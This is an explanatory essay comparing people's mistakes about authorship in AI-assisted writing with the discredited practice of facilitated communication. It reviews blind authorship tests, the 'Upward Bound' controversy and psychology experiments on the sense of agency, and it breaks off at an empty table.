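# Misattributed authorship in human–AI co-writing and the lessons of facilitated communication

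## What are misattributed authorship and facilitated communication?

Misattributed authorship is a sincere mistake about who produced an idea or a text. Suppose a town planner asks a chatbot how communities could prepare for severe weather. She picks "resilient infrastructure" from its list of ideas and writes a few lines on her own about roads and power lines that can withstand floods. A week later, a colleague asks where the idea came from, and she sincerely answers that she thought of it herself. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) tested much the same situation and found that people correctly named the source of such an idea only about 38% of the time.

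The planner was co-writing, which means producing a text with a language model that supplies ideas, wording or both. People also make the opposite mistake and credit their own words to someone else. The best-tested case is facilitated communication (FC), a discredited technique in which a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person, the client, who is supposedly typing. Controlled tests showed that the facilitators were writing the messages, and most facilitators did not know it.

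### Five meanings of "author"

People use the word "author" to mean at least five things. They usually don't need to say which they mean, because in ordinary writing all five describe the same person. In the planner's case, they no longer all do.

Origin is the historical fact of where a text's content came from, whatever anyone feels or remembers. It can be split, as when the chatbot originated the planner's idea and she originated the wording. In *AI, Communication Aids and the Challenge of Authentic Authorship*, Griffiths, Broomfield and colleagues (2025) compare FC with language models built into devices that speak for people who cannot. They split origin differently, into creating the intent behind a message and generating its content. By that division, the planner supplied the intent, because she wanted something on severe weather, and she and the chatbot generated the content together.

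Sense of agency is the feeling of having caused and controlled an action and its result. The planner chose an item from a list and typed every word that followed, so she rightly felt in control. That feeling justifies her in concluding that she did the typing, but not that she had the idea.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text is one's own. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) distinguishes this feeling from legal ownership and connects it with identity, since people often treat what they make and display as representing themselves. The planner could feel strongly that the paragraph was hers and still remember that the idea came from the chatbot.

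Declared authorship refers to whom a person publicly names as the author. The planner's memo carries her name, and would even if she had pasted in the chatbot's text whole. Declared authorship can differ sharply from how much a person feels the text is theirs. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant wrote entire postcard messages for some participants. They felt little ownership of the messages but did not name the AI as the author.

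Accountability means answering for the text. If the memo misstates the cost of a flood wall, the head of department will ask the planner to explain. Accountability usually comes from having one's name on the text or from one's job, and has little to do with origin. A minister, for example, answers for a speech that an aide wrote.

Misattributed authorship, in the strict sense, is a mistake about where words or ideas came from. Feelings of agency and ownership may cause this mistake, and a false statement of authorship may result from it. But someone who feels that a borrowed idea has become "hers" and still says where she got it has not misattributed it.

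### Concealment, and the two directions of error

A writer may leave the model out of a byline by honest mistake or deliberately. *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition* (2025) describes an "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people tend to privately credit AI-generated text to the AI but not disclose this publicly. These writers know where the text came from, so their silence isn't misattributed authorship, though it may still be serious in some settings, such as an examination.

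A reader cannot tell the two apart, because the printed name is the same in both. A record of the session would help, because it would surprise the planner but not someone who was concealing the model's part.

People can be sincerely wrong about authorship in two ways. They can claim something that came from elsewhere, as the planner did. Psychologists call it cryptomnesia when someone remembers another person's idea but takes it for a new idea of their own. People can also disown something they produced themselves. When they credit their own action, such as pressing a key, to someone or something else, it is called action projection.

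Misattribution causes problems in both directions. Zindulka and colleagues point out that writers who mistake a model's content for their own may trust a document more than it deserves. They may also find an error in it, wrongly blame themselves, and think less of their own expertise. Writers who err the other way may declare one of their own ideas AI-generated and lose credit for it. Pressure to disclose more is therefore only a partial remedy, because if writers who are unsure all start to credit the model, they will make fewer false claims of authorship but more false disclaimers.

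### The origins and practice of facilitated communication

The form of FC that spread in the 1980s and 1990s began in Australia with Rosemary Crossley. In 1974 she became a playleader at St Nicholas Hospital, an institution for severely disabled children in Melbourne. There she met Anne McDonald, whose cerebral palsy was so severe that she couldn't speak, walk or eat without help. McDonald also had a diagnosis of severe intellectual disability. According to the Anne McDonald Centre's *Dr Rosemary Crossley's Story*, a tribute by the organisation Crossley co-founded, Crossley looked for a way for McDonald to communicate by pointing, first at choices on a board, then at word blocks, letter blocks and finally a board of letters. This brought Crossley into conflict with her superiors. McDonald eventually asked to leave, the state health commission refused, and she won her release in the Supreme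 Court of Victoria. She lived with Crossley and Crossley's partner for the next thirty-two years.

In 1986 Crossley opened a communication centre. Most of its first clients had cerebral palsy. People with Down syndrome and Rett syndrome came later, as did a growing number of autistic people. Her method, Facilitated Communication Training, started with the helper's hand on the client's and aimed for the client to communicate independently eventually. The tribute credits her with showing repeatedly that people had been wrongly diagnosed with intellectual disability. It also records the criticism that the method let helpers impose their own messages.

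Douglas Biklen, a professor of special education at Syracuse University, popularized the method in the United States. Viadero (1992), in *Keyboard Helps Autistic Youths Find Their Voices, Advocates Say*, reported that a few Americans had used forms of it since the early 1960s, but credited Biklen with its rapid growth. Biklen encountered Crossley's work in 1989 and doubted it at first, but changed his mind after watching her. He and his staff then trained more than 1,500 facilitators in about two years. Biklen suspected that the vast majority of autistic people could do academic work close to that of their non-disabled peers if given a means of expression.

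In a session, the client points to letters, pictures or objects on a board or keyboard while the facilitator touches or holds some part of the client's arm. *Facilitated Communication* (2018), by the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), the professional body for speech therapists in the United States, lists the usual points of support as the hand, wrist, elbow or shoulder. According to *Clever Hands* (Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow, 2003), facilitators using Crossley's method were supposed to support the pointing finger and guide the arm back, and to avoid influencing what the client typed. Many facilitators tried to "fade" their touch over time, moving from the hand to the elbow and then to the shoulder.

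Viadero watched one such pair. Bernard was a 17-year-old at a residential school who had until recently communicated with three hand signals. His speech therapist, Julie Hunt, put her index finger under his wrist while he typed, haltingly and with many stray letters, on a small keyboard that printed his words. Hunt had been sceptical of the method and had kept her students on picture boards for a long time because, she said, she had to convince herself. The sensation of her students pressing towards the letters convinced her. "Once you feel them making the movement, there's no need to guide them," she told Viadero.

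Hunt had another reason for believing. One day Bernard typed that he had been swimming at the weekend. When he indicated that he had not gone to the town pool, she asked whether he had used the children's pool or got a new one, and he typed "new one". She doubted it, but then learned that staff at his group home had brought in an empty hot tub for the residents to splash in. Hunt thought she could not have supplied this information, but her question had offered "new one" as one of two possible answers. Critics were already comparing FC to a Ouija board, a parlour game in which players rest their fingers on a pointer that spells out messages none of them feels they are composing.

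Nothing in Hunt's account suggests fraud, and Wegner and colleagues conclude the same about facilitators in general. Hundreds of facilitators reported a strong impression that the client was the source of the messages, and it seems unlikely that so many people were lying. This is the main reason for treating FC as misattributed authorship. It also means that a facilitator's honesty, which colleagues and parents could often vouch for, was no evidence about who had written the message.

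Soma Mukhopadhyay developed a later variant, the Rapid Prompting Method, for her autistic son, and most people who have used it since are also autistic. According to ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* (2018), an instructor teaches something and then asks about it, at first offering two written answers to choose between and later a full set of letters. The instructor typically doesn't touch the client's hand, but holds the letter board, often moves it, and prompts the client with speech, gestures, or acts such as tearing paper or handing over a pencil. Spelling to Communicate is a closely related method. ASHA worries that moving the board, like moving the client's hand, can bring the finger and the letter together under the influence of the helper's expectations.

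There is less evidence about who authors the messages in the newer methods than in FC. Researchers have put FC through many blind authorship tests, which give the facilitator and the client different information so that the answer shows whose knowledge produced it. ASHA found no such test of the Rapid Prompting Method, and the National Autism Center's *Position Statement on Spelling to Communicate, Rapid Prompting Method, and Facilitated Communication* (2026) reports that proponents have still not produced one. *Facilitated Communication and Rapid Prompting Method* (2026), from the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities (AAIDD), cites considerable evidence that facilitators author FC messages. For rapid prompting, it cites a lack of evidence and similar concerns about authorship. AAIDD supports neither method, and lists one national organisation, the Autism National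 Committee, that takes the opposing position.

### How a model's text gets into a document

Human–AI co-writing has no such standard procedure, and it is far more common than facilitated communication. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham et al., 2025) found that writing is the most common work-related use of ChatGPT. A model's words and ideas can enter a document in several ways, and a single document may combine all of them.

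In the simplest case, the user types a request into a chat window, reads the reply, and copies some or all of it into a document. Until then, the model's text stays separate from the user's, under its own heading. Inline suggestions appear in the document itself, where the writer can accept, reject or overwrite them keystroke by keystroke, and the model's words look the same as the writer's on the finished page. The choice of interface seems to affect what people ask for. In a comparison of writing tools in *Script&Shift* (2025), people with a chat window tried to get complete essays from a few points in the prompt, while people with inline help asked for passages to be transformed or elaborated.

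In rewriting, the user gives the model a draft and gets back an altered one. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) generated drafts with five requests of this sort: revise an essay, rewrite it at a similar length, revise its grammar, expand its ideas, or finish it from the first paragraph alone. A user might describe any of the five as "getting help with my essay", but a grammar request is meant to leave the user's argument unchanged, while a request to finish the essay leaves most of the argument to the model.

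Users contribute much more than the first prompt. The technical writers in *Look Before You Prompt, and After* (2026), 17 of whom had written tutorials with language models, assembled drafts from many responses and then reworked them. One expanded the model's boilerplate to make it "more human". Another told the model to look only at what the writer had already written and turn it into a coherent paragraph. After a few rounds, a sentence may contain the user's point in the model's phrasing with the user's corrections, so neither can be named as its sole author.

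Knowing who began typing also doesn't reliably show where the ideas came from. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior* (2026), six of the eight participants with unlimited access to a model started their essays themselves and then asked it for help, though this is a small group. In both groups that had a model, the largest share of requests concerned brainstorming and developing arguments. A student could therefore write the opening and most of the later sentences alone and still get the central argument from the model.

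### Opposite mistakes

The errors in FC and the planner's memo are hard to explain together because they run in opposite directions. The facilitators credited someone else with whole messages they had produced themselves, while the planner took credit for an idea that came from the chatbot. A general tendency to flatter oneself would explain the planner's error, but it would have led facilitators to claim the messages, which were sometimes the most impressive thing to come out of the session. A general readiness to see intelligence in the other party would explain the facilitators' error, but it would have led the planner to credit the chatbot.

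The mistakes also happen at different times. Hunt formed her belief as the letters appeared, with her finger under Bernard's wrist. The planner knew on the day which window the idea had come from, but forgot during the following week.

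## Who writes facilitated messages?

Julie Hunt could not have determined who was writing by paying closer attention to her finger under Bernard's wrist. In an ordinary session the facilitator has heard the question, can see the room and often knows the answer, so a correct reply could have come from either person. The University of Texas at Austin's *Prisoners of Silence*, a textbook chapter on FC, treats this as a problem of correlation. Because the client and the facilitator share the same surroundings, watching them cannot separate what one knows from what the other knows. An experimenter has to give them different information to do that.

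### The blind authorship test

Suppose a client and a facilitator sit side by side with a partition between them. The experimenter shows the client a picture of a key and the facilitator a picture of a cup. Neither can see the other's picture. The experimenter asks the client to type the name of what he sees, and the facilitator supports his hand as usual. They might produce four kinds of answer.

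- **"Key."** Only the client had this information, so it must have come from him, barring luck or a leak such as a reflection in a window. Experimenters run many trials with different pictures to make luck unlikely.
- **"Cup."** The client never saw a cup. The facilitator's knowledge produced the word, whatever she felt while the hand was moving.
- **Another word, such as "dog".** The client may have misnamed his picture, or the facilitator may have guessed. The message did not get through, but the answer does not show who wrote it.
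- **A string such as "kxoi".** Again the message did not get through, and the letters could be anyone's.

The experimenter also needs trials in which the client and the facilitator both see the picture of a key. If they type "key", this shows that the pair can name a picture in this room with this keyboard, though not which of them wrote the word. If the same pair then fails whenever the pictures differ, the cause can't be that the client is unable to type the word or that the keyboard doesn't suit him. In a simpler version of the test, the facilitator sees no picture.

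The test shows only whose knowledge produced particular words, so a client who fails it may still know that he saw a key.

Howard Shane, a communication specialist at Boston Children's Hospital, used this design in 1992, when lawyers in an abuse case asked him to check allegations that a 16-year-old girl had supposedly typed. He showed the girl and her facilitator images that only sometimes matched. According to *An autism breakthrough, or an illusion?* (2026), a New York Times report that the Oman Observer reprinted, every object they named correctly was one the facilitator had seen.

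### What happened when the facilitator did not know

The O.D. Heck Developmental Center in Schenectady, New York, took up FC in 1991, and its staff were soon facilitating 25 people with autism. Wheeler, Jacobson, Paglieri and Schwartz tested the method there and published the results in 1993. They chose the 12 clients who used FC most competently and nine facilitators. *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an account on a website that opposes FC, reports that nine of the 12 clients regularly typed full sentences or held long conversations. The facilitators firmly believed in the method, and the researchers expected to find at least some evidence that the messages were valid.

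The clients saw pictures of familiar objects and typed what they saw under three conditions. In the first, a facilitator supported them but could not see the picture. In the second, they typed without physical support, though the facilitator could encourage them. In the third, the client and the facilitator each saw a picture, and the two pictures could be the same or different. Staff unfamiliar with FC judged the answers.

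The results devastated the facilitators. In 180 scored trials, the researchers found no clear correct answer when the facilitator had not seen the client's picture. When the two pictures differed, the only correct labels were for the facilitator's picture, according to the study's abstract in SUNY Cortland's *Abstracts*. The pairs typed many answers, some of them unintelligible, some naming what the facilitator had seen, and some correctly spelled but unrelated to either picture.

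An experimenter can also recreate, with controls, the episode that impressed Hunt, when Bernard typed about a hot tub she had not heard of. The experimenter shows or tells the client something while the facilitator is out of the room or cannot hear, then the facilitator helps the client type about it. Eberlin, McConachie, Ibel and Volpe (1993) screened facilitators from both the pictures and the spoken questions. They tested 21 people with autism before FC, at its start and after 20 hours of training. Some facilitators reported during training that their clients were showing new abilities, but no client showed unexpected literacy on the screened tests.

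These studies leave open the possibility that FC works for people who were not tested. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi (2014), in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*, tried to address this by testing every pupil who used FC at the only two schools in a Finnish city reported to use it regularly. The 11 pupils were aged 7 to 15 and had used FC for one to three years. The researchers also tried to make the test feel ordinary. The school's speech therapist, who already knew the pupils, ran it in short sessions and stopped if anyone seemed uncomfortable. She asked the facilitators to close their eyes while she showed the pupil an object, rather than putting up a screen.

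The pairs answered correctly 81 times out of 100 when the facilitator knew the answer, but only 3 times out of 190 when the facilitator didn't, even counting partly right answers. Word difficulty can't explain the gap, because the researchers used nearly the same everyday objects, such as a ball and a watch, in both conditions. The pairs named 83% of these objects when the facilitator could see them and 2% when she could not.

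The three successes are weak evidence for the pupils' authorship. One pair typed "pocketknife" for a pocketknife but had just typed the same word for a ball. Another pupil read "a boy eats" and the pair typed "boy boy drives". In the strongest of the three, the pupil read "watch" and the pair typed "end of writing", then typed "watch" after the researcher asked the pupil to continue.

The wrong answers are more informative. In one task, the pupil saw a picture of a rabbit asleep in a cage while the facilitator had only the word "sleeps". The pairs typed "girl sleeps", "girl sleeps at home" and "girl sleeps in the bed and it is night", and nobody mentioned a rabbit or a cage. Someone who knew only that something was sleeping, and had to invent the rest, would be expected to give answers like these.

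FC also hid some pupils' abilities. One girl saw a teddy bear eating honey and wrote almost exactly that by herself, using all ten fingers. With a facilitator, she produced a nonsense phrase. One boy could write his name with a pen, but with a facilitator whose eyes were closed he typed "gåujy". The boy's result is weaker evidence, because a facilitator who can't see the keyboard may steady a hand badly even if she isn't choosing the letters. But when the researcher turned the keyboard face down, only two pupils turned it back over. The others kept tapping the blank side, guided by facilitators who had not noticed.

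### What the reviews and professional bodies conclude

Schlosser, Balandin and colleagues (2014), in *Facilitated communication and authorship*, reviewed the research on facilitated communication (FC) for the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication (ISAAC), whose field is communication aids for people who cannot rely on speech. They concluded that the facilitators were writing the messages. Results depend heavily on method. Saloviita and colleagues looked at the studies published since 1999 and found that every study using controlled message-passing produced evidence against FC, while every study relying on uncontrolled observation supported it. One team rejected FC based on its controlled trials but defended it based on its clinical experience.

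ISAAC adopted a position statement based on the review. Communication Matters (2019), a British organisation for people who use communication aids, reports that a large majority of ISAAC's board voted for it and that the United Kingdom and one other chapter abstained.

Hemsley, Bryant and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic review of facilitated communication 2014–2018 finds no new evidence*, then searched for newer studies in which clients had written the messages themselves. They found none and called their review "empty". It shows only that nobody has produced a success to set against the earlier failures. Unlike the 2014 review, it adds no new failures to the record. Hemsley and colleagues also counted at least 19 professional bodies that had warned against FC.

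The Transmitter's *Still no proof for facilitated spelling methods* describes a review by Schlosser's team, which found 5,856 publications mentioning the Rapid Prompting Method, a letterboard method, or its variants. None adequately tested who was writing. A journal was due to publish one such test in 2018 but withdrew it after the facilitator, the client's mother, revoked her consent, saying the paper had compromised her identity. An abstract still online reports that the researchers used blinded and unblinded trials and found no evidence of authentic communication, though one unpublished case is too little evidence to condemn the method.

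ASHA, like AAIDD, advises against both FC and the letterboard methods. The 2026 joint statement by the National Autism Center and the May Institute also covers FC, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' advice to reporters. Some politicians have been more supportive. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, appointed users of assisted spelling to a federal autism panel. According to KFF Health News' *MAHA's Treatments for Autism*, the panel passed a resolution by one of them, Elizabeth Bonker, calling on the government to reimburse training in the method.

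### Why the messages were so convincing

Before anyone ran controlled tests, observers had what looked like good reasons to believe that the messages came from the disabled person. One was the facilitators' evident sincerity, which rules out fraud but not an honest mistake.

The messages were also fluent. In Finland, school staff considered six of the 11 pupils intellectually normal or even superior because of what they had typed through FC. One boy, asked why he didn't type with everybody, answered in error-free Finnish that not everyone could do it and "I want to be sure that I will be understood right". The same boy later typed "gåujy" for his own name. Fluent text shows only that someone fluent took part, and the facilitator in every session was fluent. The pupil who gave the fastest and most detailed answers in the picture test also produced some of the clearest signs of a facilitator's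 influence. All his sentences were free of errors and elaborated on the facilitator's cue words.

The most careful early defence came from Biklen and colleagues, who studied 22 people using FC in 1991. They argued that these people wrote their own messages because each had their own typing errors, phonetic spellings and unusual phrases, as well as their own movements and level of independence. They also pointed to messages containing information that the facilitator was not thought to know. Saloviita and colleagues answer that typing through another person's hand may itself create odd spellings and phrases, and that differences in movement don't show who chose the letters. They accept that unknown information would be important evidence, but only if somebody controlled what the facilitator knew, which nobody did in Hunt's hot-tub story.

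For a similar reason, a consistent style is weak evidence that the client wrote the messages. A facilitator who works with the same client for years forms an idea of how he talks, and she may keep to it, as a novelist keeps to a character's voice, even without realizing it.

### The case for the clients

Proponents object first to the test. They argue that someone treated as incapable all his life may become anxious when he has to prove himself, and that a facilitator's emotional support is part of what makes typing possible. *Presuming Autistic Communication Competence and Reframing Facilitated Communication* describes that support as helping the client with attention and self-regulation as well as movement. On this view, a sceptical experimenter removes support the client needs. Some people also have trouble finding a particular word on demand, so naming pictures could be a poor measure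 of what they have to say. Elizabeth Vosseller, who founded Spelling to Communicate, points out that people once dismissed deaf people as cognitively impaired too.

The moral part of this objection has some weight. It is humiliating to have to prove that one's words are one's own, and most people never have to. *Sound and Fury* goes further, arguing that questioning FC users' competence without evidence functions as hate speech because it undermines their chance to exercise their rights.

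The objection doesn't fit the results, though. Anxiety could lower the number of correct answers, but the same Finnish pupils did well with the same therapist when she had the information, so anxiety would have to affect them mainly when she lacked it. Anxiety also doesn't explain why a client would type the name of a picture that only the facilitator has seen. Saloviita and colleagues allowed for word-finding trouble by accepting approximate descriptions. Eight of ten pupils could point to pictures on request without help, so a general inability to point probably wasn't holding them back.

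Evidence of another kind would be a better reply, and the leading example is Jaswal and colleagues (2020), *Eye-tracking reveals agency in assisted autistic communication*. They fitted nine nonspeaking autistic letterboard users with head-mounted eye-trackers and asked them questions while an assistant held the board. The users pointed to about one letter a second, rarely misspelled anything, and looked at most letters about half a second before touching them. Their pauses resembled those of fluent non-autistic spellers. Jaswal and colleagues reasoned that an assistant would struggle to cue one letter out of 26 every second, and that a user waiting for cues would not look ahead so regularly.

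The eye-tracking evidence makes crude cueing less likely than it might seem, and it is the best evidence the proponents have. But the assistant was present, held the board and could hear the questions. A user who has learned to follow small signals might look at the signalled letter and then touch it, and the eye-tracker would record the same sequence. An earlier study found a loose but statistically significant link between where an FC user looked and where he pointed, although he had failed the message-passing tasks. Looking before pointing is therefore compatible with failing the blind test. Researchers could combine the two methods by tracking the user's eyes while asking about something the assistant has not seen.

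Motion-sensor evidence has the same difficulty. Faure, Legou and Gepner (2021), in *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, reported a case in which the client's movement towards the keyboard began before the facilitator's. This is consistent with Hunt's feeling that her students were pressing towards the letters, but a person can start a movement that somebody else then steers.

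The other main line of evidence comes from stylometry, the statistical study of writing style. Researchers count features that writers rarely control deliberately, such as common words and short runs of letters, and use the counts to measure how much texts differ. *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) applied this method to about 565,000 words from two Italian FC centres. Seven clients at one centre had all typed with the same facilitator, and ten at the other had worked with several. If the facilitators were the only source, texts typed with one facilitator should not group by client, but the analysis found a distinct style for each client as well as traces of the facilitators. The paper concludes that the texts are "coauthored".

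According to the study, stylometry can't show whose thoughts a text expresses. A facilitator may adopt a different manner for each client, or discuss different things with each. Clients may also affect the text without composing it, for example through the keys their hands tend to drift towards. However, FC texts from different Italian clients share many oddities, including rare words, invented adverbs and inverted sentences. Critics quoted in *Systematic Reviews*, a list on the same website that opposes FC, say that young autistic people who write independently don't produce these "creative" features. This suggests that FC has a style of its own, which is hard to explain if each client is composing his own messages.

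Still, "coauthored" may be right in a limited sense, because the blind tests don't rule out that clients contribute something to the messages. But in those tests, clients did not convey a simple piece of information when the facilitator lacked it, and people who act on a message usually need to know where its information came from.

Lastly, proponents point to people who began with assistance and now type alone. Tito Mukhopadhyay, the first user of rapid prompting, published an autobiography at 11 and, according to the New York Times report, later wrote and typed on his own. His mother says that about 15 of the thousands of nonspeakers she has trained have done the same. Critics dispute even Tito's independence. Typing alone is excellent evidence that a person can write now, but it doesn't show who wrote that person's earlier, assisted messages, or whether people who still need someone to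 hold the board are writing their own.

David Amaral, an autism researcher at the University of California, Davis, believes that assisted spelling may help a subset of people. He calls message-passing "a very reasonable strategy" for finding them, provided that researchers test enough people. Alexandra Woolgar, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, is running her own blinded tests. In *Who Is Really Communicating?*, Shane challenges anyone who dislikes the standard procedure to propose another that reliably tells the two possible authors apart. He puts the burden of proof on the proponents, which seems fair, since they are asking others to rely on the messages.

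### The dispute over "Upward Bound"

In March 2026 Hogarth, an imprint of Penguin Random House, published *Upward Bound*, a novel about the residents and staff of a day centre for disabled adults. Its named author is Woody Brown, a 28-year-old autistic man with very little spontaneous speech, who has degrees from UCLA and Columbia. He points to letters on a laminated card held by his mother, Mary Brown, who speaks the words aloud. After the two appeared on NBC's *Today* show on April 1, the book became a bestseller.

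In mid-April, Daniel Engber reported in The Atlantic that he had watched the broadcast at quarter speed. Brown's finger appeared to be tapping letters unrelated to the fluent sentences his mother was speaking, according to *In all topics, asking difficult questions is uncomfortable* (The Irish Times, 2026). Katharine Beals, a linguist and longtime critic of these methods, told Engber that "you can see that he's not pointing to the letters". KFF Health News also reported that, as far as viewers could see, the letters did not match Mary Brown's words and often looked like gibberish.

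Brown replied to Engber in an email sent through his mother, and attributed the doubts to a failure to presume intelligence in disabled people. In a June interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, he said that some people were convinced he was "a puppet for the actual author, who is supposedly my mother". He added that nobody at Columbia had questioned his authorship, and that people there had seen him type in person. A critic who quotes these remarks in *News Roundup Part II, January-July 2026* (2026), a survey of the coverage, doubts that they are Brown's. Ward (2026) reported in *Woody Brown depicts diversity in communication through bestselling novel "Upward Bound"* that Brown spelled out at a UCLA reading in May that he preferred to ignore "all hoopla".

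None of these statements can settle whether Brown is the author, because all of them reached the public through a communication partner, so their authorship is in dispute too. If he did write them, they are his defence of his own work, and it is easy to see why he would find the dispute insulting.

The broadcast gives good reason to think that the sentences viewers heard did not come from the letters Brown was touching. It is weaker evidence about the novel, which took shape over years off camera, although nobody has described a different method of writing it. The footage also doesn't show what Mary Brown believes, and the record of FC gives ample reason to think that a helper in her position could be entirely sincere.

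Hogarth declined to say whether it had checked the authorship before publication. Brown's teachers defended him, with some qualifications. Mona Simpson, who supervised an early draft at UCLA, did not doubt his authorship but conceded that his mother might "intuit some of what he's intending". Rivka Galchen worked with both Browns over four semesters at Columbia, and her early worry about influence faded as she watched them. In remarks from The Atlantic that Singal (2026) reproduces in *The Woody Brown Saga Required A Number Of Institutional Failures*, she said she couldn't know which of her students had girlfriends who wrote their prose or which used AI, and that she felt she had to "take it on faith".

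Galchen is right that teachers take most authorship on faith. But she has little to examine when a student uses a chatbot alone at home, while the Browns were in front of her. Someone could have shown Brown a picture while his mother was out of the room and asked him about it when she came back. The Irish Times reports that nobody has independently tested whether he can communicate without his mother, and that apparently nobody has asked to.

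## How do people judge whether an action is their own?

Blind tests can show that a facilitator chose the letters, but not why she felt that someone else was choosing them. Explaining that feeling requires knowing how people come to feel that an action is their own. Psychologists have mostly studied this with movements much simpler than writing, such as pressing a key, steering a cursor or waving a hand. In one of their two main accounts, the sense of agency comes from the brain's predictions about the body's own movements. In the other, people infer that they caused an action from what they were thinking and what was happening around them, much as they would infer the cause of anything else.

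### Comparing the predicted result with the actual one

The prediction account, called the comparator model, began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. According to *The Senses of Agency and Ownership* (Braun, Debener and colleagues, 2018), when the brain sends a command to the muscles, it uses a copy of the command to predict what the person will feel and see. The movement feels self-made if the signals from the senses match this prediction, and not otherwise. For example, someone who presses the K key expects to feel the key give way and to see a "k" on the screen. If a "p" appears instead, she suspects that the keyboard is at fault.

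The model explains motor control well, but whether it explains the feeling of agency is less clear. Some people who have lost an arm feel that they can move the missing arm at will, although no signals come back from it. Patients who have lost sensation in their limbs still report agency over movements they guide by sight. Defenders can amend the model to fit such cases, for example by supposing that the brain simulates the missing signals. Braun and colleagues report that these cases require many such amendments but don't refute the model.

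The comparator model has a more basic limit for questions of authorship, because it concerns only the consequences of a movement. Suppose the planner's word processor offers to complete her sentences. She types "The town should invest in", the words "resilient infrastructure" appear in pale grey, and she presses Tab to accept them. The words turn black, as she expected. Because the result matches her expectation, the model predicts a strong sense of agency, whether or not she had ever had the idea herself.

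### Inferring agency from thoughts and circumstances

Wegner and Wheatley developed the inference account in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999). They ask the reader to imagine looking at a tree on a windless day and thinking that a certain branch is about to move. The branch then moves, and later the same thing happens again. Most people would begin to feel that they were somehow moving it. They wouldn't feel this if the branch had moved before they thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if they noticed a lumberjack working on the tree.

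Wegner and Wheatley think people are in the same position with their own arms and legs. People feel that they willed an action when a thought of it comes just beforehand (priority), when the thought matches what happens (consistency), and when they can see no other likely cause (exclusivity). Timing matters because a thought that has left the mind is hard to connect with a later action. Wegner and Wheatley guessed that the useful interval might be as short as three seconds or as long as thirty.

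They also made a larger claim, that unconscious processes cause both the thought and the action, so the experience of willing is an illusion. Philosophers have challenged this claim on several grounds. Misattributed authorship doesn't depend on it, because people who even partly infer their own agency can infer it wrongly.

The three cues give some idea of what might happen when the planner accepts the grey words. Researchers developed them for movements, so applying them to writing is an inference.

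She would seem to be the author under the priority cue. She reads "resilient infrastructure" a second or two before it enters her document, so she is already thinking of the phrase when it appears. She got the thought from the screen, but the cue depends only on when she had it.

Consistency would also support her sense of authorship, because the words she accepts exactly match the words she has just read. Most writers' own sentences match their prior thoughts less closely. If the accepted words also roughly match something she already meant to write, she has better grounds for calling the point hers.

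Exclusivity should protect her from error at first. The grey text is an obvious rival cause, and while she is looking at it she is unlikely to think she composed it. When she rereads the memo later, though, nothing on the screen indicates another cause.

### The "I Spy" experiment

Wegner and Wheatley tested the priority cue with a device modelled on a Ouija board. Each of 51 undergraduates sat across from an accomplice of the experimenters who posed as another participant. Both put their fingertips on a small board mounted on a computer mouse, and together they moved a cursor in slow circles over a picture of about 50 small toys. After about 30 seconds, the participant heard music through headphones, the signal to stop the cursor. The participant also heard single words, supposedly as a mild distraction. After each stop, the participant marked a line from "I allowed the stop to happen" to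 "I intended to make the stop", and the researchers converted the mark into a score from 0 to 100.

On most trials, the experimenters' accomplice let the participant stop the cursor anywhere. On four trials, the accomplice followed secret instructions to steer it to a particular toy, such as a swan, and stop it there. The participant heard the toy's name 30 seconds, 5 seconds, or 1 second before this forced stop, or 1 second after it.

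Participants gave the forced stops an average score of 52, close to the 56 they gave to stops they had been free to make. They rated forced stops as more intended when they heard the word 1 or 5 seconds beforehand than when they heard it 30 seconds beforehand or just afterwards.

Hearing "swan" probably didn't lead participants to help push the cursor towards the swan. Wegner and Wheatley checked for this in the free stops. The cursor ended an average of 7.6 cm from a toy when the participant had just heard its name, and 7.8 cm away when the word named something not in the picture. The difference was not statistically significant.

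The experiment is famous, but its evidence is limited. The accomplice often failed to force the stop, which left only 27 to 40 usable responses at each timing, and only eight participants gave usable responses at all four timings. Every forced stop also came with a matching word, so the results can't show whether a well-timed word raised the feeling of intention above its usual level or a badly timed one lowered it.

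The rating is also ambiguous. In interviews afterwards, participants often said they had searched the picture for the toy they heard named. Someone who was looking for the swan and wanted to stop there could truthfully say she intended the stop, even though her partner made it.

### A shared action, or a thought that caused one?

Reimer (2020) argues in *Against the Illusory Will Hypothesis* that participants never experienced a thought as the cause of the stop. They were moving the board with someone else, each responding to the other's pushes. When the experimenters asked how much they had intended a stop, participants probably considered how much their own hand had contributed. They couldn't tell exactly, so they answered somewhere in the middle.

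This reading explains the strangest result, that even the free stops scored only 56. The philosopher Sven Walter pointed out that a stop people experienced as fully intended should score close to 100. Reimer adds that people acting alone usually know whether they meant to do something, and wouldn't call it half intended.

Reimer's reading explains the timing effect less well. If participants were only estimating the push of their own hand, it is unclear why they would answer differently when they heard "swan" one second beforehand than when they heard it 30 seconds beforehand. The most likely explanation is that they were judging their share in a joint action and that a well-timed thought inflated their estimate. That would weaken the claim that conscious will is an illusion, but it would make the experiment more relevant to co-writing, where people also judge their share of joint work.

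Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of "I Spy". The closest follow-up is the "wheel of fortune" experiment, which Braun and colleagues describe. A participant and a computer each moved a grey square rapidly around a grid, in opposite directions. When the participant pressed a key to stop, a black square appeared, supposedly marking where either the participant's square or the computer's had been. In most conditions the experimenters had fixed its position in advance. Participants felt more control over the result when the experimenters had shown them that position beforehand, even if it appeared too briefly to notice consciously. This supports the idea that a preview increases felt control, though the task was different and there was no human partner.

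### Feeling control over someone else's hands

In *Vicarious Agency* (2004), Wegner, Sparrow and Winerman used a setup that left no doubt about who was moving. Each participant stood in front of a mirror in a smock, with their arms at their sides and out of sight. A helper stood behind them, hidden by the smock, and reached both arms forward to where the participant's arms would normally be. The helper then followed recorded instructions such as "wave hello with your right hand", which some participants could also hear. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they had felt that they controlled or willed the movements.

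| What the participant heard | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
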